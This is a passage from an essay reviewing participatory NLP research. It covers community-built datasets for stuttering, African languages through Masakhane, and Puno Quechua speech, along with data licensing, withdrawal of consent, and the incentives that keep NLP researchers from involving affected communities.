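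A model with no preference would score about 50, and one that rated the stereotype more likely in 700 of 1,000 pairs would score 70. The word "straight" is much more common than "bisexual", which could distort a simple comparison of the two sentences. For models that predict missing words, researchers usually compare only the probabilities of the words that both sentences share. In the example, they would compare the probability the model assigns to "can't be faithful" after each identity.

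Felkner and colleagues found considerable bias in the models they tested, all of which are now obsolete. They also trained models further on either news articles about LGBTQ+ people or social media posts by them. Both reduced the bias somewhat, and the posts worked better. This comparison uses LGBTQ+ people only as a source of text, so it doesn't show what changes when they have a say in the research.

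Respondents' answers to the survey determined which stereotypes the benchmark contains, but the researchers chose its format. That format can detect a preference between two sentences but not, for example, a chatbot that gives a lesbian couple worse advice about adoption. The score is also hard to compute for many of today's strongest models, because it requires the probability of a whole sentence, which their developers usually don't let outsiders see.

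Sometimes the important decision is whether to have a label at all. Speech datasets routinely record each speaker's gender, and annotators have often guessed "male" or "female" from the voice. Sheppard and colleagues note that this can misgender people. Asking the speakers avoids the guess, but in a public dataset an honest answer can reveal to anyone that a speaker is transgender or non-binary. The researchers propose that a community should discuss such matters before recording begins, and that each speaker should decide how others may use their own data, but they have not yet built a dataset this way.

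### How could a study show that the labels got better?

"Better labels" could mean at least three things. Annotators might agree more, the people described might find the labels more accurate, or a model trained on the labels might work better. These can conflict. Suppose annotators have to mark every "um" as a stutter. They will agree almost perfectly, and a model will easily learn the rule and score highly on test clips labelled the same way. But the speakers will object that they were only thinking. A rule that separates thinking from stuttering would probably lower both the agreement and the score, even if the speakers were right.

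Most of the projects compared something, but none of them isolated the effect of giving people a say in the labels.

| Study | What it compared | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Sridhar and Wu | Old and new labels for the same clips | Whether others who stutter would choose the new labels |
| Tang and colleagues | Those labels, and different annotators' versions of other recordings | Whether the new guidelines improve agreement or models |
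| Gong and colleagues | Models before and after training on StammerTalk's recordings | Whether the same recordings with ordinary labels would have helped as much |
| Wilson and colleagues | Two ways of arriving at categories, without measurements | Whether the new categories work better |
| Dinkar and colleagues | NGOs' wishes and the contents of existing datasets | Whether the missing information leads to better replies |
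| Felkner and colleagues | Models trained further on two kinds of text | Whether stereotypes from a survey reveal bias that crowdworkers' stereotypes miss |

A fairer test for stuttering would have four groups of annotators label the same recordings. Two groups would be people who stutter and two would be people who don't, with one group of each kind using the old guidelines and the other using the co-designed ones. All four would get equal training, time and pay, so that extra care could not explain the result. If the new guidelines helped both kinds of annotator, it was worth involving people who stutter in writing them. If only the annotators' own experience of stuttering made a difference, a team could get the same benefit by hiring people who stutter to apply somebody else's rules. That would support employing them as annotators, but it would weaken the instrumental argument for giving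 them a say in the guidelines.

The speakers could then judge the labels for their own recordings without knowing which version was which. This would be stronger evidence than the approval that Tang and colleagues report, since people may be polite about a project they contributed to. The researchers should also choose speakers who had no part in writing the guidelines.

Testing models is harder, because a model trained on one set of labels has an advantage on test clips labelled the same way. The researchers would need measures that don't depend on either set of labels, such as how often a voice assistant interrupts a speaker during a block, or whether it carries out the command the speaker meant to give.

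People who stutter may want different things from the same program. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026) compares 228 research papers with what people who stutter and speech therapists say they need, and a test could measure outcomes chosen from that kind of survey. The speakers whom Tang and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted a smart speaker to ignore their stuttering and get the words right. But Tatianna, whom a job interviewer had once thought less competent because of her stutter, wished she had a transcript that showed her stutter, as evidence. Improving a program for one of these aims can make it worse for the other. When Sridhar and Wu compared two versions of Whisper, the newer one made fewer errors overall but was worse at transcribing repeated words.

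## What changes when communities collect and control the data?

StammerTalk is unusual in NLP because people from the affected community ran the data collection. Groups that do this must also decide who may use the dataset and on what terms. The largest effort of this kind is Masakhane, a network of researchers and speakers of African languages.

### Speakers who build and judge their own translation programs

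Few African researchers were working in NLP when Masakhane began. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) reports that only five of the 2,695 author affiliations at the main NLP conferences in 2018 were African institutions. Written material was also scarce. In May 2020, for example, Luo had 4.2 million speakers but no Wikipedia articles.

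The network started in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning event. *Masakhane* (2020), an early paper about the network, lists the members' names in random order after a symbol meaning "for all", which stands for the whole community.

Members joined without fixed roles. A teacher who wanted to translate school materials could follow a tutorial, train a small translation model on Google's online computers, and tell other members what kind of text her language lacked. Members met weekly by video and voted on the agenda. Thirty-three of them contributed the benchmarks, each choosing the languages they cared about most. The models translated from English into 39 African languages, and from French into two more.

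Most of the training text came from JW300, a collection of missionary translations, because little else existed. The usual test would have used more text from JW300. Masakhane's members could also read the output, so 11 volunteers, often with help from family or friends, corrected 707 translations in nine languages within ten days. Some of the sentences came from a COVID-19 survey and others from TED talks.

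Nekoto and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference version. On JW300, the Igbo model scored 34.9 and the Yorùbá model 38.6. On the COVID-19 survey, with the volunteers' corrected versions as the reference, the Igbo score fell to 11.9 and the Yorùbá score rose to 85.9. A corrected version normally resembles the program's output more than an independent translation does, so 11.9 is an even worse score here than it would be against an independent translation. One reason for the low Igbo score was that the training text mixed dialects and the volunteer had to settle on one.

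The Yorùbá score may be too high, because in most languages a single volunteer made the corrections, and a lenient one who changed little would produce a high score. Still, the exercise revealed a problem that the standard test had not shown. Nekoto and colleagues treat the number of people, languages and results as evidence that participation works, but they had no similar project without participation for comparison. Paid translators might have found the same problem, if anyone had been able to recruit them for Dendi or Fon.

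### Names in the news

The network's next large dataset was for named entity recognition, the task of finding names in text. *MasakhaNER* (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) covered ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Luo, Nigerian Pidgin, Swahili, Wolof and Yorùbá. Two to six native speakers of each language marked people, places, organisations and dates in news articles. They were not paid, but all of them are among the paper's 61 authors.

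Native speakers helped select and correct the text before labelling started. They avoided news sources that mixed dialects or used non-standard spelling, which an outsider could easily have downloaded with the rest. For the enlarged dataset, *MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022), they restored accents and other marks missing from Yorùbá articles. Yorùbá readers need these marks to pronounce words correctly.

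The community had less influence over other parts of the design. The four types of name follow a 2003 English dataset, except that dates replace its vague "miscellaneous" type. Annotators learned the task from an American guide. The articles were meant to come from local sources, but those for five of the ten languages came from the African services of the BBC, Voice of America or Deutsche Welle.

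Agreement between annotators was at least 0.96 in every language on a version of kappa for several annotators, and it was perfect in Kinyarwanda, Luo, Swahili and Wolof. But the annotators discussed their differences in workshops and corrected their labels before Adelani and colleagues calculated the scores, so the scores don't show how often people agreed independently. Discussion among speakers is probably a better way to settle a label than a majority vote, but it leaves no record of what they disagreed about.

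The alternative for many of these languages was WikiAnn, a dataset made by a program that copied labels from English Wikipedia through links between pages. In *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages*, Lignos, Holley and colleagues (2022) found errors even in its English part, where "If I were a boy" was labelled as an organisation and "I was glad" as a place. When they added WikiAnn to the MasakhaNER training data in seven languages, accuracy fell by 1.6 points out of 100 in Amharic and 0.9 in Igbo. In the other five languages, the difference could be due to chance.

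This is good evidence for having people who know the language label the data, but weaker evidence for giving them control of the data, since hired speakers might have labelled the same articles equally well. Two of the researchers had also worked on MasakhaNER.

### Masakhane in 2026

The network had produced datasets for 21 languages by the time Adelani (2022) summarized his work with it in *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*. The network's later AfroBench combines 22 datasets in 64 languages. For another benchmark, IrokoBench, people translated three existing tests into 17 languages.

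*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies AfroBench and IrokoBench as "dependent innovation". Africans led the work on both, but AfroBench relied on computing credits from Google and OpenAI, and IrokoBench relied on five short-term grants and credits. Many of AfroBench's tasks were also originally in English.

Funding has since grown. According to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026), the Masakhane African Languages Hub is collecting data in 50 languages and hopes to record 500 hours of speech in each. With the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google's charitable arm, it offers grants of up to 250,000 US dollars. *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (Brittle Paper, August 2026) reported that the Hub had picked 26 projects from more than 800 applications.

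In 2020 any member could start a benchmark for her own language, but an applicant for a grant now has to convince the Hub first. The network can keep full control of each dataset and still depend on outsiders for money and computers. Those outsiders could end the work by withdrawing that support, without overruling a community's decision.

### Four phases in Puno

About 465,000 people speak Puno Quechua, in southern Peru. Their schools teach almost entirely in Spanish, so most of them cannot read or write their own language. For them, a program that understands speech could be more useful than one that needs typing. Huaman, Gamarra Lafuente and colleagues (2026), in *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua*, describe how they built a speech dataset in four phases:

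1. In planning, the team settled on Puno Quechua as a variety in its own right. Earlier projects had often merged Quechua varieties whose speakers cannot always understand one another. The team also formed partnerships with a university in Puno and the local community Illariy Ch'aska, and assessed the community's needs.
2. In preparation, it chose a licence, wrote sentences and questions about farming, health care and technology, and translated Mozilla's recording website, Common Voice, into Puno Quechua.
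3. In collection, volunteers chose whether to read aloud, speak freely, listen or write, and community members checked the recordings.
4. In deployment, the team published the data, gave participants certificates and vouchers, and planned to assess the project's effects.

The campaign ran in January and February 2026. Of the 396 people who registered, 151 contributed and 31 completed the whole campaign. Including earlier recordings, the dataset contains 66 hours of usable speech. People transcribed and validated 36 of those hours, and a program transcribed the other 30. The bottleneck was unscripted speech, because few speakers can write down what they hear. Volunteers recorded 35.3 hours of it, of which only 14.7% had been validated.

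The data made a small model very accurate on similar recordings. After training on all 66 hours, Huaman and colleagues' best model got 2.1% of words wrong in read sentences and 3.2% in free speech. The best existing models got 25.9% and 11.1% wrong, though on a different selection of recordings. On 16 minutes of speech from radio and social media, the new model did worse than an existing model about 25 times as large, getting 27.4% of words wrong compared with 23.7%. The new model had therefore learned the campaign's kind of recording better than the language in general. But it needs only about 2 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with about 30 for the existing model, which matters in a region where few people own powerful computers.

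The local partners were involved from the start, and volunteers could choose their tasks. However, the team fixed the licence in the second phase, before the campaign began. Anyone who disliked the licence could decline to take part, but Huaman and colleagues describe no way for volunteers to change it.

### Who may use the data?

Under CC0, the licence they chose, the creators give up their rights as far as the law allows. A school in Puno may use the recordings without asking, paying or naming the source, and so may a company in California that sells the resulting product back to Peru. This suits a team that wants as many developers as possible to support the language, and it spares small groups the work of handling requests.

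African researchers and lawyers have raised doubts about this kind of openness. At a June 2025 panel, summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025), speakers discussed how licences such as CC0 may let outsiders extract value from African language data and return nothing. Everyone has the same right to use the data under such a licence, but a large company has far more computers and engineers to use it with.

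One response is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL. CIPIT, a law research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, explains in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* that ordinary open licences do not account for differences between users. NOODL has tiers whose conditions depend on where users are and how developed their countries are, and it aims to secure benefits for the communities behind the data. CIPIT's *NOODL* page reports that Maseno University in Kenya applied the licence in 2025 to datasets in Dholuo (also called Luo). In *NOODL*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, Tarkowski (2026) still calls it an experiment with both promise and limits.

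*The Esethu Framework* (2025) proposes another arrangement, in which income from licences pays for more data. Its first dataset contains speech in isiXhosa, a South African language, and training on it improved speech recognition by up to 4.6%. This result shows that the recordings are useful, but not that enough customers will buy licences to keep the dataset growing.

Te Hiku Media, the Māori company that runs the language technology project Papa Reo, keeps much tighter control and refused to license its recordings to outside developers. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) names Papa Reo and Masakhane as models for community-led language technology, although the two treat outsiders very differently.

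| Arrangement | Who may use the data | What users owe |
|---|---|---|
| CC0 (Puno Quechua) | Anyone, for any purpose | Nothing |
| CC BY-NC (MasakhaNER) | Anyone, for non-commercial purposes | Credit to the creators |
| NOODL (Dholuo) | Users in different places, on different terms | Depending on the tier, a benefit to the community |
| Esethu (isiXhosa) | Licensees | Fees, at least from some, which fund more data |
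| Te Hiku's control (Māori) | Te Hiku, which has refused outside developers | Not applicable to those it refuses |

Tighter terms also restrict people who share the community's aims. A non-commercial licence excludes a two-person company in Kampala as well as Google, which is the problem NOODL's tiers are meant to solve. Licences can also conflict with each other. Van Gassen (2026) points out in *Open but Incompatible* that nobody may publish a dataset that merges text under CC BY-SA with text under CC BY-NC, because the first licence requires the merged dataset to permit commercial use and the second forbids it. If a language has only two small collections, this conflict can prevent anyone from publishing the only dataset large enough to be useful.

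A licence also gives power to whoever holds the rights, who may not be the speakers. If a university records villagers and owns the recordings, it chooses the licence. Even under protective terms, the villagers have a say only if a separate agreement gives them one, for example through seats on a committee that approves users. Hutchinson and colleagues add that Indigenous groups may have claims to the cultural knowledge in a recording as well as to the recording itself.

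### What happens when someone withdraws?

Suppose a woman in Puno gives 20 minutes of speech to an open dataset and changes her mind a year later. As with the abuse dataset, the organisers can delete only their own copy. CC0 doesn't require people who downloaded her recordings to delete them, or even to say that they have them. Privacy law may give her separate rights, but she would have to find those people first.

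Removing her influence from a trained model is harder still. Training adjusts millions of numbers a little at a time, and each recording affects many of them, so there is no separate part of the model to cut out. The sure way is to train again from a version that never included her recordings. Researchers have also developed "unlearning" methods, which alter a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never received certain data, but proving that nothing remains is difficult.

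Retraining is realistic for a small project. Huaman and colleagues ran their experiments on a single graphics card, so they could replace their models at modest cost. But they have published those models, and other people could keep copies of the old ones. If a large company had mixed her recordings into a general speech model, retraining would cost far more, and she would have no way to demand it under CC0.

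A community that keeps its data has better options for removing a speaker's recordings. Te Hiku holds both the recordings and the system it trained on them, so it could delete a speaker's recordings and retrain the system. A licence for outside users could require them to delete recordings on request, stop using affected models and retrain them by a fixed date. To enforce this, the community would need a list of users, a record of which recordings each one received, and enough money to pursue a user who ignored the request. Even then, it would often have to rely on users' honesty, since a finished model contains no list of the recordings used to train it.

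### When being in the dataset gives someone away

StammerTalk's members chose to publish their recordings, partly because they wanted people to hear how they speak. Publishing could be dangerous for other groups. Sheppard and colleagues consider the case of a speech dataset by and for queer people, and mention programs that supposedly detect whether someone is gay and the use of location data to target clinics for transgender patients.

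Removing names and gender labels would not make such a dataset safe. Everyone in it belongs to the community, so anyone who recognises a voice learns that the speaker belongs too, which the speaker may have kept from an employer or a parent. Conversations about people's lives would be the most useful material for studying how they talk, but they would also contain the most private details. A speaker might mention a former partner who never agreed to be in the dataset.

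Yet leaving queer speakers out also has drawbacks. Sheppard and colleagues cite a study that tested speech recognition by gender with only 8 to 86 speakers per language in the category "other", too few for firm conclusions about how well programs recognized their speech.

Their framework has four phases. A group first defines the community and says openly who is missing. It then settles the project's goals, the kind of speech to collect and the rules for access. Next it agrees on how people can contribute, whether by recording, annotating or organising, and how to credit them. Finally, each person decides about their own participation and data. The group can also return to earlier phases. For instance, if it learns that public release would keep people in hostile countries from taking part, it may restrict access and then invite a wider set of speakers.

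Sheppard and colleagues point to Databrary, a library of research videos of children, as a middle ground between publishing everything and sharing nothing. Researchers may use it only if they have had ethics training and belong to an institution with an ethics board. Similar requirements for a dataset about queer people would prevent casual misuse, but they would also exclude many queer people who don't work at a university, and might leave them unable to consult data about themselves.

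The framework leaves open which decisions need the whole group's agreement. If nine of ten speakers want public release, the group can leave out the tenth speaker's recordings, but the release will still contain information about her if the others talk about her. Trust is another difficulty. Sheppard and three colleagues, who all list Meta's research laboratory among their affiliations, cite interviews in which transgender and non-binary users of voice assistants expressed deep distrust of AI developers. Speakers could reasonably insist that another organisation hold the recordings.

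### Who does the work?

Community control requires people to give their time. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of this work. It describes how World Wide Dishes, a collection of 765 dishes that people linked to 106 countries, with names in 131 languages, depended on "community ambassadors", volunteers who liaised between contributors in their home regions and the organisers.

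The ambassadors' appeals on social media brought in few dishes, so they turned to friends and relatives. One said people trusted her because she had been organising free classes in Lagos for six years. Contributors asked for WhatsApp groups instead of mailing lists, and ambassadors ended up running the project from their personal phones. When contributors in the Democratic Republic of the Congo could not reach the website, an ambassador filled in the forms for them.

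The consent form was another problem. The University of Oxford's ethics reviewers had approved it, and contributors could read it in translation, but ambassadors reported that people did not understand terms such as "cookies", so the organisers wrote a shorter version. Hutchinson and colleagues describe a related risk in Australia, where Indigenous people have been known to answer "yes" to non-Indigenous questioners without fully understanding the question. A signed form is weak evidence of consent in such a setting, and discussing it with contributors matters more.

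Open licensing created work as well. The organisers could publish a photograph only if they could show they had the right to, and many contributors had copied theirs from the web. Ambassadors held regular sessions to explain the rules, but the organisers still had to delete submissions of uncertain origin, along with the cultural knowledge they contained. The final collection has 372 verified images, fewer than one for every two dishes.

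The project had no money to pay contributors, so some ambassadors hesitated to ask people they knew and worried that they were exploiting a sense of duty. Most contributions came from Africa, and the organisers wondered how far people had felt that they must either take part or be left out of AI altogether. The work was also unevenly shared. Four people supplied Algeria's 85 dishes, and one person supplied all 33 from the Philippines. These counts leave out the mothers and grandmothers who explained recipes to contributors over the phone.

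Participants shaped the result in early group discussions by adding questions the organisers would not have thought of, such as which utensils people use and at what time of day they eat a dish. But the evidence about their experience comes mainly from reflections by nine ambassadors who were also core organisers, and contributors' words appear only as the ambassadors remembered them. People who found the project a nuisance may not have told the friend who recruited them.

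### Do communities benefit?

Many projects justify this work by its benefit to the community. In *Beyond Good Intentions*, Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla (2026) examined how 100 papers on multilingual NLP and low-resource languages describe their purpose. Of these papers, 55% listed serving a particular community as a goal, and 48% listed reducing inequality. The researchers judged that 42% of the papers relied on weak support, such as anecdotes, unproven threats, self-citations, or broad promises with little connection to the technical result.

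A paper with a typical gap in its argument begins with the fact that a language is dying, presents a benchmark for it, and concludes that the benchmark helps to save the language. The language may be dying and the benchmark may be excellent, but the paper does not show that the benchmark will lead parents to speak the language to their children.

The same study's appendix gives less negative figures: 85% of the papers set out an explicit path from what they built to a defined outcome, and only 14% served a community in a merely vague way. These figures don't contradict the 42%, because a paper could fall into several categories and could state a path without supporting it. Ousidhoum and colleagues did not report how many of the 55 papers that promised to serve a community were also among the 42 with weak support. The two groups probably overlap, because vague promises of community benefit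 were one of the signs of weak support, but they need not, since 55 and 42 add up to less than 100.

The researchers started with well-known papers, then found others by following citations and searching for words such as "revival" and "decolonization". This non-random method would tend to turn up ambitious language. Two of the researchers did the coding, mainly from abstracts and introductions, where authors make their largest claims. The results are therefore a warning about how researchers in this area write, but they don't measure how much good the projects do.

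Ousidhoum and colleagues also question whether participation leads to research careers. They found that the number of papers in the ACL Anthology with more than 15 authors rose from 9 in 2019 to 135 in 2025, and that first-time authors on these papers almost never published there again. But many of these papers have nothing to do with participatory research, and someone who first published in 2025 has had little time to publish again. MasakhaNER has a better record. Of the first paper's 61 authors, 24 also worked on its successor a year later, though some of them were already established researchers. A speaker who spent a few weekends labelling names may also never have wanted a research career.

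The standard of proof should also be the same for every language. Researchers who publish an English dataset seldom have to show that it improved anyone's life, only that others can use it to train or test models. Ousidhoum and colleagues accept that making a resource can be worthwhile in itself, and warn that reviewers may expect more of work on other languages than of work on English. They advise asking whether a paper would make the same claim about a language with plenty of resources.

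By that standard, several of these datasets have already proved useful. *MudawanSn* (2026) translated 1,271 Wolof sentences from MasakhaNER into Arabic, creating a resource for a language pair that had none. This was possible because the sentences were clean, native speakers had written them, and the licence allowed it. The Puno Quechua recordings likewise let anyone measure how badly a speech program handles that variety. To claim that the recordings serve the variety's 465,000 speakers, the team would need different evidence, such as how many people still use a voice tool built on them after six months, and whether they can do something with it that they previously had to do in Spanish.

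## Why do NLP researchers rarely build datasets this way?

Community-run projects have produced useful datasets, but they take months of meetings, messages and checking, much of it unpaid. That much work might deter researchers in both NLP and HCI, since both have to find people, pay them and wait for replies. A cause can explain why participatory research is less common in NLP than in HCI only if it makes participation harder or less rewarding in NLP.

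### Credit for models and fast results

A doctoral student with three years of funding could train a new model, test it on a well-known benchmark and submit a paper within months. Agreeing on labels with an association of disabled people could take her a year, and the association might then decide that it doesn't want the dataset. If conferences and future employers mainly value high scores, working with the association puts her career at risk.

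Wilson and colleagues suggest that NLP's fast pace and its focus on leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark score, probably explain why participatory design is less common there than in HCI. They mention this in passing and don't test it.

Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had published participatory work. The academics among them described pressure to publish quickly, find money for their students and qualify for tenure (a permanent post). Many academic projects also last only a semester, which is too short to build a relationship with a community. These accounts show what makes participation hard to sustain, but not why most NLP researchers never try it, since all 12 had done so and only one worked on conversational AI.

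Work on data also has a lower status than work on models. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 53 people in India, the United States and four African countries who were building AI systems for purposes such as cancer detection and wildlife protection. They saw models as the way to win prestige, citations and jobs, while careful work on data was slow and hard to track or reward. Clients expected "magic" and were reluctant to pay for good data collection. The interviews date from 2020, and only five of the 53 people worked mainly on NLP.

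The low status of data work is a better explanation for why researchers neglect data than for why they leave out the people affected. NLP researchers publish plenty of datasets, so they can get credit for making one. But 10,000 labelled posts count as a dataset whether crowdworkers labelled them in two weeks or the labels took two years to negotiate. The reward system therefore probably discourages slow, unpredictable work more than it discourages data work.

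### Old datasets are free and make comparison easy

Suppose a team has written a new program for answering hateful posts. If it uses an existing dataset, it saves the cost of collecting examples and can compare its score with those in earlier papers. If it builds a new dataset with a charity, it has to run the earlier programs on that dataset before it can compare scores. Each paper that reuses the old dataset adds another score to compare against, which makes the dataset more attractive to the next team.

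Counterspeech research has followed this pattern with the CONAN dataset. Dinkar and colleagues worry about a ceiling effect, in which scores on an old dataset stop rising and no longer show which program is better.

Reusing datasets can also make participation seem irrelevant to a person's job. In *Advancing Data Equity*, Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025) asked NLP practitioners in the United States about involving diverse communities. One replied, "Not so far in my work, since data is usually already collected."

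Heavy reuse of a few datasets can't be the whole explanation. Reuse is much less concentrated in education research than in counterspeech research, yet the share of education papers that involved teachers was about as small as the share of counterspeech papers that involved NGO workers. Evidently, researchers who collect their own data also leave out the people affected.

### Funders want a plan before the first meeting

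Research funders usually want to know what a project will do, with whom and by when. A team that intends to let a community choose the task can't yet provide these details. According to Wilson and colleagues, demands for detailed plans make it easier to plan no engagement than to risk a community's refusal.

Their own three projects handled this differently. The Scottish Gaelic team needed a concrete proposal to get funding, which partly explains why the researchers largely ran the procedure themselves. The Equally Safe Online team had to settle much of its topic and scope before it engaged properly with its partner NGOs. The careers service helped to fund the chatbot research, so the team had a link with its staff from the start, and the staff defined the chatbot's task. This suggests that an organisation has more influence if it helps to fund the research, which few charities can afford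 to do.

The timing of funding also causes problems. An NGO may agree to take part and then wait so long for the funder's decision that its circumstances change. One academic told Delgado and colleagues about starting a multi-year project hoping to find outside money later. If the money doesn't come, participants who have already given their time are left with an unfinished project.

Partners may also have to bear costs. The partner organisations in Equally Safe Online contributed their staff's time in kind, while other organisations that joined the sessions received money.

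These accounts, from people who ran the projects, show how a funder's rules can restrict what participants get to decide. However, HCI researchers apply for grants under similar rules. Funding therefore helps explain why researchers in both fields usually fix a project's purpose before involving anyone, but it is a weaker explanation for why NLP lags behind HCI.

### Whom to call and how to work with them

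Even researchers with enough time and money need contacts among the people they want to involve. Dinkar and colleagues mention a 2024 counterspeech paper by Jones and colleagues, who explained that they used crowdworkers because they lacked direct access to NGO staff. Delgado and colleagues interviewed someone who admitted that their team had started with the people it could easily contact, which left out the people it most wanted to help.

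In participatory research, the researcher has to lead a discussion, notice who isn't speaking and make sense of hours of transcripts. Wilson and colleagues point out that a team without these skills has to bring in outside collaborators, which makes the project more complicated. Researchers and participants also need time to find words that both understand.

Computer science courses rarely prepare people to build datasets this way. The practitioners who spoke to Sambasivan and colleagues had learned on small, clean datasets that someone else had prepared. Their courses hadn't covered how to design data collection or a labelling task. Yet 74% of them had to collect data from scratch, working through partners in the field. Many said they were unprepared, and some gave up on their projects.

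One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. The patrollers who guarded the area told the team that the predicted locations were wrong, and the team then learned that most past attacks were missing from its data. If the patrollers had followed the model, they might have concentrated on the wrong places and left others unprotected. They could have told the team about the missing data before anyone trained a model, but the team hadn't known to ask.

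HCI researchers normally learn to interview and observe users, so training is one cause that differs between the fields. NLP teams can hire HCI researchers, but this may keep the people who build the model away from the participants. One interviewee told Delgado and colleagues that the HCI people talked to participants a lot, "but I hardly got to talk to them at all".

### Targets that managers set

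Managers in large organisations often set measurable targets that staff must use to justify their projects. One person interviewed by Delgado and colleagues said these targets "trickle down" from the top, so anyone who wants to put participants' interests first has to fight with management. Delgado and colleagues present this as an industry problem, but they list the interviewee as working for a non-profit, so it may be more widespread. Another interviewee said that business needs determined which groups the team had to include. A third, who worked in industry, said that "participatory" could mean two hours of someone's time, and thought this was better than nothing.

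*Going public* (2023), an interview study of commercial AI laboratories, found interest in public participation but few projects. These were informal and isolated, and often had low priority. Companies also had little incentive to announce that they used participatory methods, even when they had publicly committed to fairness.

Cunningham and colleagues heard similar complaints in a focus group of five practitioners. A language engineer who had spent about two years as an annotator said meeting deadlines had mattered more than data quality. She also thought companies might avoid looking for bias because fixing it costs money and admitting it harms their reputation.

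Targets don't necessarily rule out participation. Some people in industry argue that participation makes products more profitable, and a manager who agreed could set a target for it. Companies also employ HCI researchers to study their users, so commercial pressure probably limits how much participants can decide in HCI as well as NLP.

### Many communities, one set of labels

In *Participation versus scale*, Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024) describe three differences between commercial AI and community-based methods. A company develops a system centrally, while community-based methods spread decisions among many groups. A company identifies its public by calculation, for instance as all accounts that post in English from Scotland, while a community consists of people who see themselves as belonging together. A company values people's input because it improves the product, while participatory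 researchers value it for its own sake.

Academic benchmarks create a similar conflict. Suppose five associations of disabled people each define abuse for the same 10,000 posts. One separates pity from insults, another counts both as abuse, and a third leaves pity out. A model would then have five scores, and their average wouldn't measure how well it detects abuse under any one definition. The researchers could impose a single definition, which would make models easy to compare but overrule at least four of the associations.

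The conflict is sometimes milder. Felkner and colleagues' benchmark of stereotypes drew on a survey of LGBTQ+ people but still gives one comparable score, because the researchers had already set its format. Comparability therefore restricts some decisions much more than others.

Young and colleagues think different choices could remove the tensions. Companies needed enormous investment to spread their systems across the world, and participation would need its own infrastructure. In a later essay for Tech Policy Press, Young adds that governments, too, tend to centralise decisions and use one system everywhere. Meanwhile, work on participation continues in individual settings. *Participatory AI* (2025), which takes a Scandinavian approach, presents five case studies from areas such as schools, agriculture and manufacturing.

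This analysis uses case studies to examine how companies work, and it doesn't measure what deters NLP researchers. Still, the preference for uniform data is a plausible cause of the gap between NLP and HCI, because NLP depends far more on benchmarks.

### Why willing practitioners don't do it

These obstacles may not fully explain why participation is rare, since most practitioners who answered the survey by Cunningham and colleagues did not call it unrealistic. Of 47 respondents, 28 said they considered involving community members from diverse backgrounds in making datasets, and 18 of these described when or how. About 84% thought it at least fairly feasible to involve outside communities in annotation.

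People who consider involving diverse communities may never do it, and the question about feasibility concerned annotation, which doesn't necessarily give participants a say in the work they do. Only nine respondents described efforts to make their datasets diverse. Some people must also have answered loosely. In a further question, 28 of the 47 respondents said that aiming for diverse data was not a factor in their work or did not apply to their role. Since 28 of the 47 had also said that they considered involving diverse communities, at least nine must have given both answers.

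The respondents were not typical either. Cunningham and colleagues recruited them in late 2023 through social media, mailing lists and professional contacts, including networks concerned with fairness in AI. Their average age was 29, and all worked in the United States. People who care about the topic are more likely to answer a survey about it, so NLP practitioners in general are probably less enthusiastic than the respondents.

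Even so, sincere support can coexist with very little practice, because a single person seldom decides. Suppose a participatory project needs approval from a researcher, her manager, a funder, a charity and a conference reviewer. If each says yes 60% of the time, independently of the others, the share of projects that succeed is:

0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

Only 8% get through, although most people at every step are in favour. Real decisions are not independent, since a determined researcher can persuade a reluctant manager. But the example shows why a change in researchers' attitudes alone might have little effect.

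When asked what problems outside annotators might face, 45% of respondents chose access to data, 45% chose the time it takes to become productive, and only 23% chose annotation quality. Doubts about ordinary people's competence thus seem to matter less than practical difficulties.

### What counts as a contribution in HCI

Sambasivan and colleagues published their interviews at CHI, the leading HCI conference. They described how problems with data arise and grow, and what designers could do about them, but presented no new model, dataset or benchmark score. An HCI researcher can publish what she learned from a year of listening to people, but an NLP researcher usually has to turn it into a dataset or a program first.

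The two fields also check their work differently. Two members of Sambasivan's team read the interviews and proposed categories, which the group then revised in discussion. The team did not calculate how closely the two readers agreed, because it treated the categories as a step in the analysis rather than its result. NLP researchers normally report a measure of agreement such as kappa, because the labels are what they produce and other people will train models on them. Each practice suits its purpose, but a reviewer who expects kappa from an interview study will probably mark the study down.

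HCI reviewers are also more used to small samples, which are sufficient for some questions. Imagine that a share p of disabled users receive a kind of abuse that the draft labels don't cover. If a team interviews n users whom it has picked at random, the chance that at least one of them has received it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the problem affects one user in five, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 12 interviewees has experienced it. One clear description is enough to show that the labels need changing. If the problem affects only one user in a hundred, the chance falls to 11%. In practice, the chances also depend on whether people bring the problem up and on how researchers pick participants, which is rarely at random. Finding out how common the abuse is takes more interviews, about 246 to estimate a share of one in five to within five percentage points.

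NLP venues do accept participatory work, especially when it comes with benchmarks, as Masakhane's did. Other participatory work tends to appear in less central venues. The guiding principles of Caselli and colleagues and the reflections of Wilson and colleagues both appeared at a workshop on NLP for positive impact. LeFevre and colleagues found that ACL authors address social goals more often when they publish outside the ACL's venues. This could be because reviewers inside the ACL are less receptive, but authors may simply want doctors or teachers to read their work. To find out, someone would have to compare reviews of participatory and conventional papers of similar quality.

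### When skilled native speakers are enough

The low rate of participation would be less of a problem if most datasets didn't need it. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. Participation is worth its cost when affected people know something that skilled annotators don't, or when a dataset imposes a judgement on people who should be able to contest it.
2. In many language tasks, any competent speaker has the necessary knowledge, and the labels describe words, not people.
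3. For those tasks, a team should hire skilled native speakers and spare everyone else's time.

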